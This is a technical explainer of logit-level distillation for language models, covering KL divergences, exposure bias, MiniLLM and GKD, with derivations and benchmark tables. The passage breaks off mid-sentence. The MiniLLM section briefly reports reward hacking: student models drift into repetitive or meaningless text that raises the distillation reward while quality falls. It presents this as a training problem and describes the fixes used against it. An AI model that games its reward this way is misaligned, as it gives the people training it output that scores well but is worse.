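# Logit-level distillation of large language models: MiniLLM, GKD, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron

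## What does a student model learn from a teacher's logits?

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. This is done mostly to save money, since large language models are expensive to run and a good student keeps much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the memory and computation. In the simplest version, the student trains only on text generated by the teacher. In logit-level distillation, it also learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each position in a text. MiniLLM and GKD, two training methods from 2023, use these probabilities, as does the distillation behind Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and NVIDIA's Minitron models.

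### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Suppose a teacher gives four candidate tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the same logits yield 0.42, 0.40, 0.12 and 0.06. The order stays the same, but the unlikely tokens become more probable. To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

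Ordinary training uses only the one token that comes next at each position in a text, rather than a full distribution over possible tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that training on such labels leaves out much of what a trained model has learned. In their example, a good image classifier gives only a tiny probability that a photograph of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers contain information about how the classifier generalises that is missing from the label.

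"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests of distillation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network had no other regularisation (protection against overfitting). In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised a single bias term that the missing examples had left too low. They chose the size of that correction on the test set, so the figure is optimistic. Even so, whatever the student learned about 3s must have come from the small probabilities that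 the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

The same thing happens at each token in a language model. Suppose a student gives the four tokens above probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01. With the usual loss, a training step pushes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the text continues with the first token, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the pushes are +0.10, −0.08, −0.01 and −0.01, so the student becomes even more certain of the first token. With the teacher's distribution as the target, the pushes are −0.40, +0.37, +0.03 and 0, so the student becomes less certain of the first token and gives more probability to the second. Enough samples of the same context would average out to the right answer, but a long context rarely occurs twice. This is why Hinton and colleagues expected that a student with soft targets could be trained on less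 data and at a higher learning rate.

Temperature has mattered less for language than it did for digits. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 on translation models and found that 1 worked best. The name "logit-level" can be slightly misleading, because most language-model methods compare the probabilities after softmax, not the raw logits. Matching the raw logits by squared error is the limiting case of distillation at a very high temperature, provided each set of logits is first shifted to average zero.

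### Three ways to train a student

Supervised fine-tuning on reference text needs no teacher. Given a prompt $x$ and a reference response $y$, training minimises $-\log q(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the student's distribution.

Sequence-level distillation, or SeqKD, keeps that loss and replaces the reference response with one that the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush derived it from a more ambitious goal, matching the teacher's distribution $p$ over whole responses:

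$$-\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. They therefore kept only the best response found by beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel.

Supervised KD works at the level of tokens. It takes a fixed set of texts, from people or from the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position:

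$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, gives the common alternative names: "soft" distillation for the token-level method and "hard" distillation for SeqKD.

In Kim and Rush's English–German experiment, SeqKD helped the student more than the teacher's token probabilities did, although the probabilities are the richer signal. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human references. Choosing the most likely word at each step, a student of 84 million parameters scored 14.7 without distillation, 15.4 with the teacher's token probabilities and 18.9 with SeqKD. With beam search at test time the gap shrank (17.6, 17.7 and 19.0). On a smaller Thai–English task, supervised KD came out slightly ahead,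 13.6 against 13.4, and the two together reached 14.2. Kim and Rush's explanation is that the teacher's beam search gives the student one narrow target on which to focus its limited capacity. The SeqKD student put on average 16.9% of its probability on its own top translation, against 0.9% for the undistilled student. The results show that the choice of text can matter more than the detail of the target, but these were small recurrent networks on a task with few good answers per input, so the ranking may not carry over to open-ended writing.

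The methods also have different requirements. SeqKD needs only the teacher's text, so it works with a teacher behind a commercial interface that returns nothing else. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) call this setting black-box distillation in *MiniLLM*. Supervised KD is white-box, which means that someone has to run the teacher and read out its probabilities. It also needs both models to share a vocabulary. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* that a vector of 50,000 teacher logits can't be compared directly with a vector of 32,000 student logits. SeqKD avoids this problem because the student can split the teacher's text into its own tokens.

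There are ways around the mismatch, but none is settled. Singh and colleagues convert the teacher's distribution into probabilities over bytes and attach a temporary byte-level output to the student. They found that no method, including their own, gave consistent gains across benchmarks. *X-Token* (2026) instead maps the student's distribution into the teacher's vocabulary. In all four teacher–student pairings, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. The usual solution is still to take both models from the same family.

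### Forward and reverse KL

To match two distributions, training needs a number for how far apart they are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical and which depends on the order of its arguments:

$$\text{forward KL} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

$$\text{reverse KL} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

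with $p$ the teacher and $q$ the student. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, reverse KL by the student's.

The table compares two imperfect students with the same teacher as before. Student A has a broad distribution. Student B has a focused one, with the same probabilities as the overconfident student above. The last four columns give each token's contribution in nats.

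| Token | Teacher | A | B | Forward, A | Forward, B | Reverse, A | Reverse, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.255 | −0.294 | −0.153 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.182 | 0.777 | −0.122 | −0.138 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.064 | 0.055 | 0.322 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.030 | 0.000 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| Total | | | | **0.34** | **0.54** | **0.65** | **0.38** |

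Student A is closer to the teacher under forward KL, and student B is closer under reverse KL. Token 2 determines the forward result. The teacher gives it a probability of 0.45 and B only 0.08, which adds 0.777 nats to B's forward KL, more than A's entire total. The same gap adds nothing to B's reverse KL, because that term is weighted by B's own 0.08. Tokens 3 and 4 determine the reverse result. A puts 40% of its probability on them and the teacher 5%, which adds 0.92 nats to A's reverse KL, though these terms are slightly negative in the forward sum.

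The two failures produce quite different text. Two times in five, Student A would write a token to which the teacher assigns low probability. Student B would hardly ever do so, but it would also almost never write token 2, to which the teacher assigns nearly as much probability as token 1.

Many papers describe their loss as cross-entropy with the teacher's distribution instead of forward KL. For training purposes these are the same thing:

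$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Cross-entropy is forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is. In the example, this entropy is 0.88 nats, so the cross-entropies are 1.22 for A and 1.42 for B, and the gap between the students is the same as under forward KL. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so its gradient is zero and both losses give the student the same updates. In reverse KL, the entropy term is the student's and changes as it learns, so it cannot be dropped.

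Textbooks usually illustrate the two directions of KL divergence by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several humps. Forward KL stretches the curve over all the humps, so it is called "mode-covering" (or "mean-seeking"), while reverse KL settles on one and is called "mode-seeking". In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) object that a language model is not limited to a bell curve. Its softmax output can take any shape over the vocabulary, and both divergences reach their minimum when student and teacher agree exactly. In their toy runs, both reached that minimum within 200 passes, but forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens first and reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones first.

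The objection is correct about the minimum, but a real student may never get near it. The toy students could adjust the logits of a single distribution freely, whereas a real student has to use one limited set of weights for every context. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, studied that case with a small model whose one weight matrix had to cover up to thousands of contexts. When the student could nearly match the teacher, the direction of the KL made almost no difference. When it could not, the old labels were roughly right. They prove that at a forward-KL optimum the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. Reverse KL usually lowered entropy, but when the task was hard enough, it also produced a student more spread out than the teacher.

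### Exposure bias

In the training described so far, the student predicts the next token of fixed text that it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own output. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

A student model calculating how many eggs remain from 3 boxes of 12 after 5 break might write "3 × 12 = 38", and then "38 − 5 = 33". The second step is correct arithmetic and a natural continuation of the first, so one wrong token makes the final answer wrong. If the teacher never makes this mistake, none of its solutions contains the prefix "3 × 12 = 38", and a student trained on those solutions isn't trained to notice the error and go back.

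*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an example in which a small student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. When a larger model scored the response token by token, it heavily penalized the tokens that began mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding tokens.

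It is less clear how much this matters in general. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, a small error rate per step leads to a total error that grows with the square of the output's length. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors do accumulate in generated text and that perplexity, the usual measure of next-token prediction, doesn't capture this. However, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that a language model given prefixes of shuffled or entirely random words still produced continuations with basic language structure, which would not be expected if errors simply compounded. Both findings can be true, since recovering grammar is presumably easier than recovering from a wrong number, and the danger is probably greatest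 in long chains of reasoning.

### Which divergence, and on whose text

The remedy that exposure bias suggests is to let the student write the text and have the teacher supply its probabilities after each of the student's own prefixes. This is on-policy distillation. It changes where the comparison happens and leaves open how to make it, as the general objective shows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

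Distillation requires choosing a divergence $D$ and a source of text, $\mu$. Supervised KD uses forward KL on fixed text, as distillation in pretraining generally does. MiniLLM uses reverse KL on text written mostly by the student, and GKD makes both choices configurable. Plain fine-tuning and SeqKD don't use the teacher's probabilities, so they can't compute reverse KL.

Distillation methods often pair reverse KL with student-written text because reverse KL, computed over whole responses, is an average over what the student would write, while forward KL is an average over what the teacher would write. A token-by-token loss can use either divergence with text from either model, and two studies from 2026 used this to vary the divergence and the source of the text separately.

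Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% across both text sources and both learning rates, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. These results fit poorly with the simple exposure-bias argument, although student-written text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle than those in training. Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy in a 0.6-billion-parameter student learning mathematics. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher they tried. Student-written text also raised it slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect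 two to three times larger.

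## Why does MiniLLM reverse the KL divergence, and does it help?

MiniLLM trains a student with reverse KL, mostly on text the student generates itself. Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL because a small model can't reproduce everything a large one might generate. Suppose a prompt asks for a book recommendation, and the teacher can accurately describe fifty novels but the student can learn only perhaps five. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to any of the fifty, so the student spreads its probability over all of them and invents plot details for those it hasn't learned. Gu and colleagues call such responses, which the teacher would almost never generate, "void regions" of the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL has no comparable penalty for omission, so the student can score well by recommending only the five novels it has learned.

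Later work supports the claim about forward KL. Ordinary pretraining minimizes forward KL with real text in place of a teacher's samples, so Zucchet and Linderman could test their entropy theorem on existing models. The theorem predicts that a fully trained model's average entropy equals its training loss, and the two matched closely for the OLMo 2 models. A model that can't fit its data therefore tends to spread probability too widely instead of becoming overconfident.

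### From the objective to a gradient

MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{q_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. In supervised KD, the weights affect only the loss on a fixed text. Here they also determine which responses the student writes, and the gradient has to account for both effects. The direct effect on the logarithm averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. For the effect on sampling, the identity $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$ turns the gradient of a probability into an average over samples. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and a token can't influence the ones before it, which leaves

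$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t R_t\,\nabla\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}, \qquad r_t = \log\frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the policy gradient of reinforcement learning, with $r_t$ as the reward for each token. The reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. For the overconfident student B in the earlier table, token 1 has a reward of log(0.50/0.90) = −0.59 and token 2 has a reward of log(0.45/0.08) = +1.73. Training therefore makes token 2 more likely, as forward KL would, but the student samples that token only 8% of the time, so it rarely gets the large reward. At this position alone, the average push on token 2's logit is +0.17, compared with +0.37 under forward KL.

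### Three fixes and the training loop

This gradient alone trains poorly. One problem is noise, since $R_t$ adds up the log-ratios of all the remaining tokens in a single sampled response. Single-step decomposition separates the current token's reward from the later ones and computes its average exactly, by summing over the vocabulary:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) \;-\; R_{t+1}\,\nabla\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

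where $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the two next-token distributions at position $t$. The KL term is ordinary token-level reverse KL. The other term credits a token for what follows it. Most later on-policy methods drop this term, which biases the gradient but greatly reduces its variance. Zucchet and Linderman cite MiniLLM as a rare exception.

Another problem is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the text gets worse. Small students in particular drifted into repeated phrases, to which the teacher gives high probability. Teacher-mixed sampling draws each token from a blend of the two models:

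$$\tilde p = \alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\,q_\theta, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

About one token in five then comes from the teacher, which makes a degenerate loop harder to sustain. The samples no longer follow the student's distribution, so each term needs a correcting weight. The exact weight is the product of $q_\theta/\tilde p$ over all tokens so far. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a single ratio can't exceed 1.25, but the product over 100 tokens could in principle reach about 5 billion. Gu and colleagues keep only the current token's ratio, which introduces some bias but makes training more stable.

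Finally, the reward favours short responses so strongly that students output nothing. Each additional token adds a log-ratio whose average is never positive, because it is the negative of a KL divergence, so longer responses tend to accumulate lower totals. To counter this, MiniLLM normalises for length by dividing $R_{t+1}$ by the number of tokens remaining.

Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning of both models on the instruction data. The student gets three passes over the reference responses, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss becomes the starting point. The main loop then repeats these steps:

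1. Sample 256 responses from the blended distribution.
2. Compute both models' probabilities at every token.
3. Make four passes over the responses in mini-batches of 64, clipping the updates to limit how far the student moves.
4. At each update, add the ordinary next-token loss on passages from a pretraining corpus, which helps the student keep its general language abilities.

Gu and colleagues trained for 5,000 updates and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Distilling LLaMA-13B into LLaMA-7B took less than 10 hours on 16 V100 GPUs.

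### Results on instruction following

The training data were about 12,500 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and responses written by people. The students were GPT-2 models of 120 to 760 million parameters, OPT models of 1.3 to 6.7 billion, and LLaMA-7B, each with a larger teacher from the same family. Gu and colleagues tested them on held-out Dolly examples and four other instruction sets (SelfInst, Vicuna, S-NI and UnNI). They used two automatic measures: Rouge-L, which is word overlap with a reference response, and the GPT-4 score, which is GPT-4's total rating of the model's responses as a percentage of its rating of the references. They also asked volunteers to compare responses to 50 SelfInst prompts. The table gives the LLaMA results.

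| Model | Dolly, GPT-4 | SelfInst, GPT-4 | Vicuna, GPT-4 | S-NI, Rouge-L | UnNI, Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 13B | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 38.5 |
| Fine-tuning only, 7B | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| Supervised KD, 7B | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 | 33.7 | 37.9 |
| SeqKD, 7B | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 | 33.7 | 37.6 |
| MiniLLM, 7B | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |

On Dolly, MiniLLM closed about half the gap between supervised KD and the teacher. The gains were larger for OPT-1.3B, which scored 60.7 on Dolly with MiniLLM and 52.7 with supervised KD. On SelfInst it scored 47.0 with MiniLLM and 36.6 with SeqKD, the better of the two distillation baselines there. MiniLLM had the higher score with a few exceptions, such as the 340-million-parameter GPT-2 on Vicuna, where both baselines scored slightly higher. In the human comparison, which used the LLaMA models, volunteers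 preferred MiniLLM to all three baselines and rated it about as good as the teacher.

The gains also fit the argument for reversing the KL divergence. On S-NI, MiniLLM had no clear advantage when the reference answer was five tokens or shorter, but it did better than the baselines on longer answers, where there are more ways to respond. In a test of exposure bias on the smallest GPT-2, the baselines' excess error kept growing with length, while MiniLLM's stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

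However, the sampling set-up may have helped MiniLLM. Gu and colleagues sampled every response at temperature 1, which favours a student with a sharper distribution because that student draws fewer unlikely tokens. Supervised KD might have closed part of the gap at a lower temperature.

Gu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives its answers matches how often they are correct. On SST2, a sentiment test, the calibration error was 0.099 for MiniLLM, 0.191 for supervised KD, 0.243 for SeqKD and 0.025 for the teacher. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the errors were 0.502, 0.682, 0.681 and 0.356, in the same order. They attribute the difference to reverse KL, but MiniLLM was also trained on a pretraining corpus that the baselines did not use. In their ablation, the loss on this corpus helped preserve accuracy on the same two tests.

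On the smallest GPT-2, MiniLLM needed length normalisation and teacher mixing to beat plain fine-tuning. The full method scored a Rouge-L of 24.6 on Dolly, compared with 23.3 for fine-tuning without distillation. Removing length normalisation lowered the score to 14.7, removing teacher mixing lowered it to 20.4, and removing single-step decomposition lowered it to 23.7. In the first two cases, the reverse KL still fell during training, but the students produced short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigns high probability. A low reverse KL on student-written text therefore does not guarantee good text.

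### Does the divergence itself matter?

MiniLLM differs from supervised KD in both the divergence it minimizes and the source of its training text. Gu and colleagues did not try forward KL on student-written text, so their results alone can't show which change helped. GKD's experiments vary the divergence and the text source separately, and several later studies compare the divergences on fixed text.

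With enough capacity and training, both divergences lead to the same student, as Wu and colleagues pointed out. The gradients show why. For a single distribution, the gradients with respect to the student's logit for token $j$ are

$$\text{forward: } q_j - p_j \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } q_j\Big(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

The forward gradient is zero only when $q_j = p_j$. The reverse gradient is zero for every token only when the ratio $q_j/p_j$ is the same for all tokens. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that ratio must be 1.

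Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) reply, in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, that students rarely reach this shared optimum in practice, and that a large vocabulary makes it harder to reach. In their toy runs with 1,000 tokens, both divergences reached similar solutions after 300 passes. With 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, reverse KL converged much faster. This is because its gradient contains the factor $q_j$, so tokens to which the student assigns low probability get almost no update, and training concentrates on the few that matter most. Gu and colleagues' argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Reverse KL helps when capacity and training time are limited, and its advantage should shrink as either one grows.

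The experiments on fixed text only modestly support reverse KL. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) point out that most comparisons use a distillation temperature of 1. They instead tuned the temperature for each divergence. All scores below are Rouge-L after training on Dolly. The studies average over different test sets, so only scores within a row are comparable.

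| Study | Student | Temperature | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Dolly only | GPT-2 120M | 1 | 23.46 | 22.62 |
| Wu and colleagues, Dolly only | TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 1 | 22.24 | 23.95 |
| Luong and colleagues, five test sets | GPT-2 120M | 1 | 16.66 | 19.34 |
| Luong and colleagues, five test sets | OPT 1.3B | 1 | 20.91 | 21.07 |
| Luong and Chen, three test sets | GPT-2 120M | tuned | 25.53 | 23.70 |
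| Luong and Chen, three test sets | OPT 1.3B | tuned | 29.08 | 28.63 |

At temperature 1, reverse KL usually scores 0.2 to 2.7 points higher than forward KL. Tuning the temperature raised forward KL's score by 5.8 points on GPT-2 and reverse KL's by only 0.5, which put forward KL ahead. A higher temperature changes the target under forward KL, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely tokens, but it mostly rescales the gradient under reverse KL. Kim and Rush's finding that a temperature of 1 works best for translation evidently doesn't carry over to these tasks. Reverse KL isn't inherently better for language models, and NVIDIA's Minitron team also found that forward KL worked better for retraining pruned models.

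### The cost in diversity

If reverse KL helps by letting the student leave things out, it might also make the student's output less varied. Gu and colleagues found almost no reduction in variety. In LLaMA-7B's responses to the Dolly test prompts, 99.0% of four-word sequences were distinct, against 99.5% after plain fine-tuning. But they computed this over single responses to different prompts, which rarely share four-word sequences anyway, so a student that answered each prompt the same way every time could still score 99%. They did not directly test how much responses to the same prompt varied, arguing that one correct response is enough for many applications. The loss on reference responses, which is sensitive to missing alternatives, rose only slightly, from 3.89 to 3.95.

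Work from 2026 found larger effects. Luong and colleagues report that 60% of two-word sequences were distinct after training with reverse KL, against 75.5% with forward KL. Average confidence was 0.91 with reverse KL and 0.75 with forward KL, and the reverse-KL students were more confident than their teachers. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that only 6.8% of a reverse-KL student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, against 18.5% of its teacher's. Other measures of the finished text show little difference. Luong and colleagues found nearly equal scores on self-BLEU, which measures overlap between a model's own outputs. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the variety of five answers to the same question, and it gave reverse KL 5.3 out of 10 and forward KL 5.23. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore stronger than the evidence for repetitive text.

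Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the gradient. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are again 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, and the student's are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The student already matches the teacher on token 1, so forward KL does not change that logit. Reverse KL pushes it up by 0.10, because concentrating on token 1 reduces the penalty for errors on the other three. The push persists unless the student has the capacity to correct those errors. Their correction, DRKL, gives the mismatch among the other tokens a fixed weight, so raising token 1 no longer reduces the penalty for it. This increased average Rouge-L from 19.34 to 20.83 on GPT-2 and from 21.07 to 23.11 on OPT. Diversity improved less, with the share of distinct two-word sequences rising from 60% to 62%. In Luong and Chen's later comparison, plain forward KL with a tuned temperature beat DRKL on both students,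 though they did not tune DRKL's temperature.

Another remedy targets tokens where the teacher is uncertain. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, describes an experiment in which the student's top token changed 84 times during training when the teacher's entropy was high and 7 times when it was low. The entropy-aware method therefore keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL at the teacher's high-entropy tokens. Estimating reverse KL from a single sampled token takes less compute but can make the problem worse. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that the noise in this estimate can reduce diversity and cause entropy to collapse early. MiniLLM avoids this noise for the current token by summing over the whole vocabulary.

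Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, use reverse KL alone but reweight its two parts:

$$\sum_v q(v)\big[-\lambda\log p(v) + (1-\lambda)\log q(v)\big], \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log|V|}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the teacher's entropy and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The best student distribution is proportional to $p^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives ordinary reverse KL. The stated aim is to imitate the teacher closely where it is confident and preserve uncertainty elsewhere. In practice the formula sharpens most targets, because $\lambda$ falls below 0.5 only when the teacher's entropy is very high (above 5.4 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000). For the four-token teacher, with an entropy of 0.88 nats, the target gives the first two tokens probabilities of roughly 0.77 and 0.23 and the rest almost nothing.

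The method still beat plain reverse KL in all three model pairs, with average Rouge-L of 21.59 against 18.09 on GPT-2, 25.70 against 23.96 on TinyLLaMA and 29.55 against 28.41 on Qwen3-0.6B. The entropy-aware method beat plain reverse KL on GPT-2 but did worse on the other two. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics and gave it eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem. With the method, it solved 71.4% of the problems at least once, against 53.4% with plain reverse KL, so a sharper target doesn't necessarily leave the student with fewer ways to reach a correct answer.

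## What does GKD gain by training the student on its own text?

Like MiniLLM, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) trains the student on its own text, but it does not use a policy gradient. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) set the source of the text and the divergence independently, so their experiments can separate the two changes that Gu and colleagues made together in MiniLLM.

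### The algorithm

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of training text that the student writes. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no greater than $\lambda$, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts at temperature 1. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed set of prompts and responses.
2. Run both models over the responses to get their next-token distributions at every position.
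3. Average the chosen divergence over the positions and update the student to reduce it.

GKD with $\lambda = 0$ and forward KL is supervised KD. The student needs ordinary fine-tuning before GKD, because the teacher's feedback on very poor text isn't useful.

The divergence can be forward KL, reverse KL or the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each model with a blend of the two:

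$$\mathrm{JSD}_\beta(p, q) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \beta p + (1-\beta) q$$

The gradient of the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like that of forward KL when $\beta$ is close to 0 and like that of reverse KL when $\beta$ is close to 1. Unlike either KL divergence, this divergence has an upper limit, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, at $\beta = 0.5$. For the students in the first table, it comes to 0.102 nats for the broad student A and 0.105 for the focused student B, so by this measure their opposite failures are about equally bad.

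Unlike MiniLLM, GKD ignores the weights' effect on which responses the student writes and treats the sampled responses as if they were fixed data. With $\lambda = 1$ and reverse KL, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\right]$$

This is the single-step part of MiniLLM's gradient, except for the division by length. It leaves out the term that credits a token for what follows it.

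Suppose a student starts a solution with a method that the teacher could carry through but the student can't. The teacher gives the opening words a high probability, so GKD corrects only the later mistakes. MiniLLM's extra term would make the opening less likely because it led to those mistakes.

In return, GKD needs none of MiniLLM's three fixes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes it simpler and more stable, though they did not use MiniLLM as a baseline. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the stability claim. It shows that the worst-case variance of the gradient grows with the square of the response length when each token's update uses only that token's loss, and with the fourth power when it also uses the losses of later tokens. Thinking Machines tried giving some weight to later tokens and saw no improvement.

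### Experiments on T5 models

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 teacher of 3 billion parameters into students of 77, 250 and 800 million, on summarising news articles (XSum), translating English into German, and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Averaged over the student sizes, the gain over the starting student from on-policy GKD was 2.1 times the gain from baseline distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on maths. These ratios can describe small differences, as in translation, where the smallest student started at 25.6 BLEU, only 2.4 points below the teacher's 28.0.

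GKD also needed less data. On XSum, the smallest student did better after on-policy GKD on 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, than after supervised KD on all the articles with their summaries. This reduction applies only to the distillation stage, since the starting student had already trained on the full set. Sampling from the student also takes more computation, roughly twice as much on GSM8K as using fixed text.

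In the ablations, training on student-written text beat training on fixed text alone in all three tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy generally kept rising as the student's share of the text grew beyond 25%. The best divergence, by contrast, depended on the task and on how the student generated its answers:

| Task | Generation at test time | Best divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Most likely token | Little difference |
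| Summarisation | Sampling at temperature 1 | Reverse KL and JSD with β = 0.9 |
| Translation | Beam search | JSD, ahead of both KL divergences |
| Maths problems | Most likely token | Forward KL, with reverse KL also strong |
| Instruction tuning | Few-shot answers | Reverse KL |

The two summarisation rows suggest that part of reverse KL's advantage comes from sampling at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature narrowed the quality differences between the divergences. Sampling at temperature 1 may also account for part of reverse KL's advantage in MiniLLM's tests. Moving from forward towards reverse KL also made the summaries less diverse.

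Of these tasks, instruction tuning is the closest to MiniLLM's setting. The reported gains there were 2 percentage points on BBH and 1 on MMLU, two broad sets of test questions that were not in the training data. The teacher was ahead of the student by about 10 points on BBH and 17 on MMLU.

These results suggest that training on the student's own text matters more than the direction of the KL divergence. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar found no advantage in using the student's text, but they compared it with text written by the teacher. The fixed text in GKD's comparisons was written by people or, for GSM8K, by a different model, PaLM 540B. Some of GKD's gain may therefore come from replacing text that was unlike what either the student or the teacher would write.

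### Adding a reward

A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. Reinforcement learning can target a goal directly, and it needs samples from the student anyway, so Agarwal and colleagues combined the two. The student maximises

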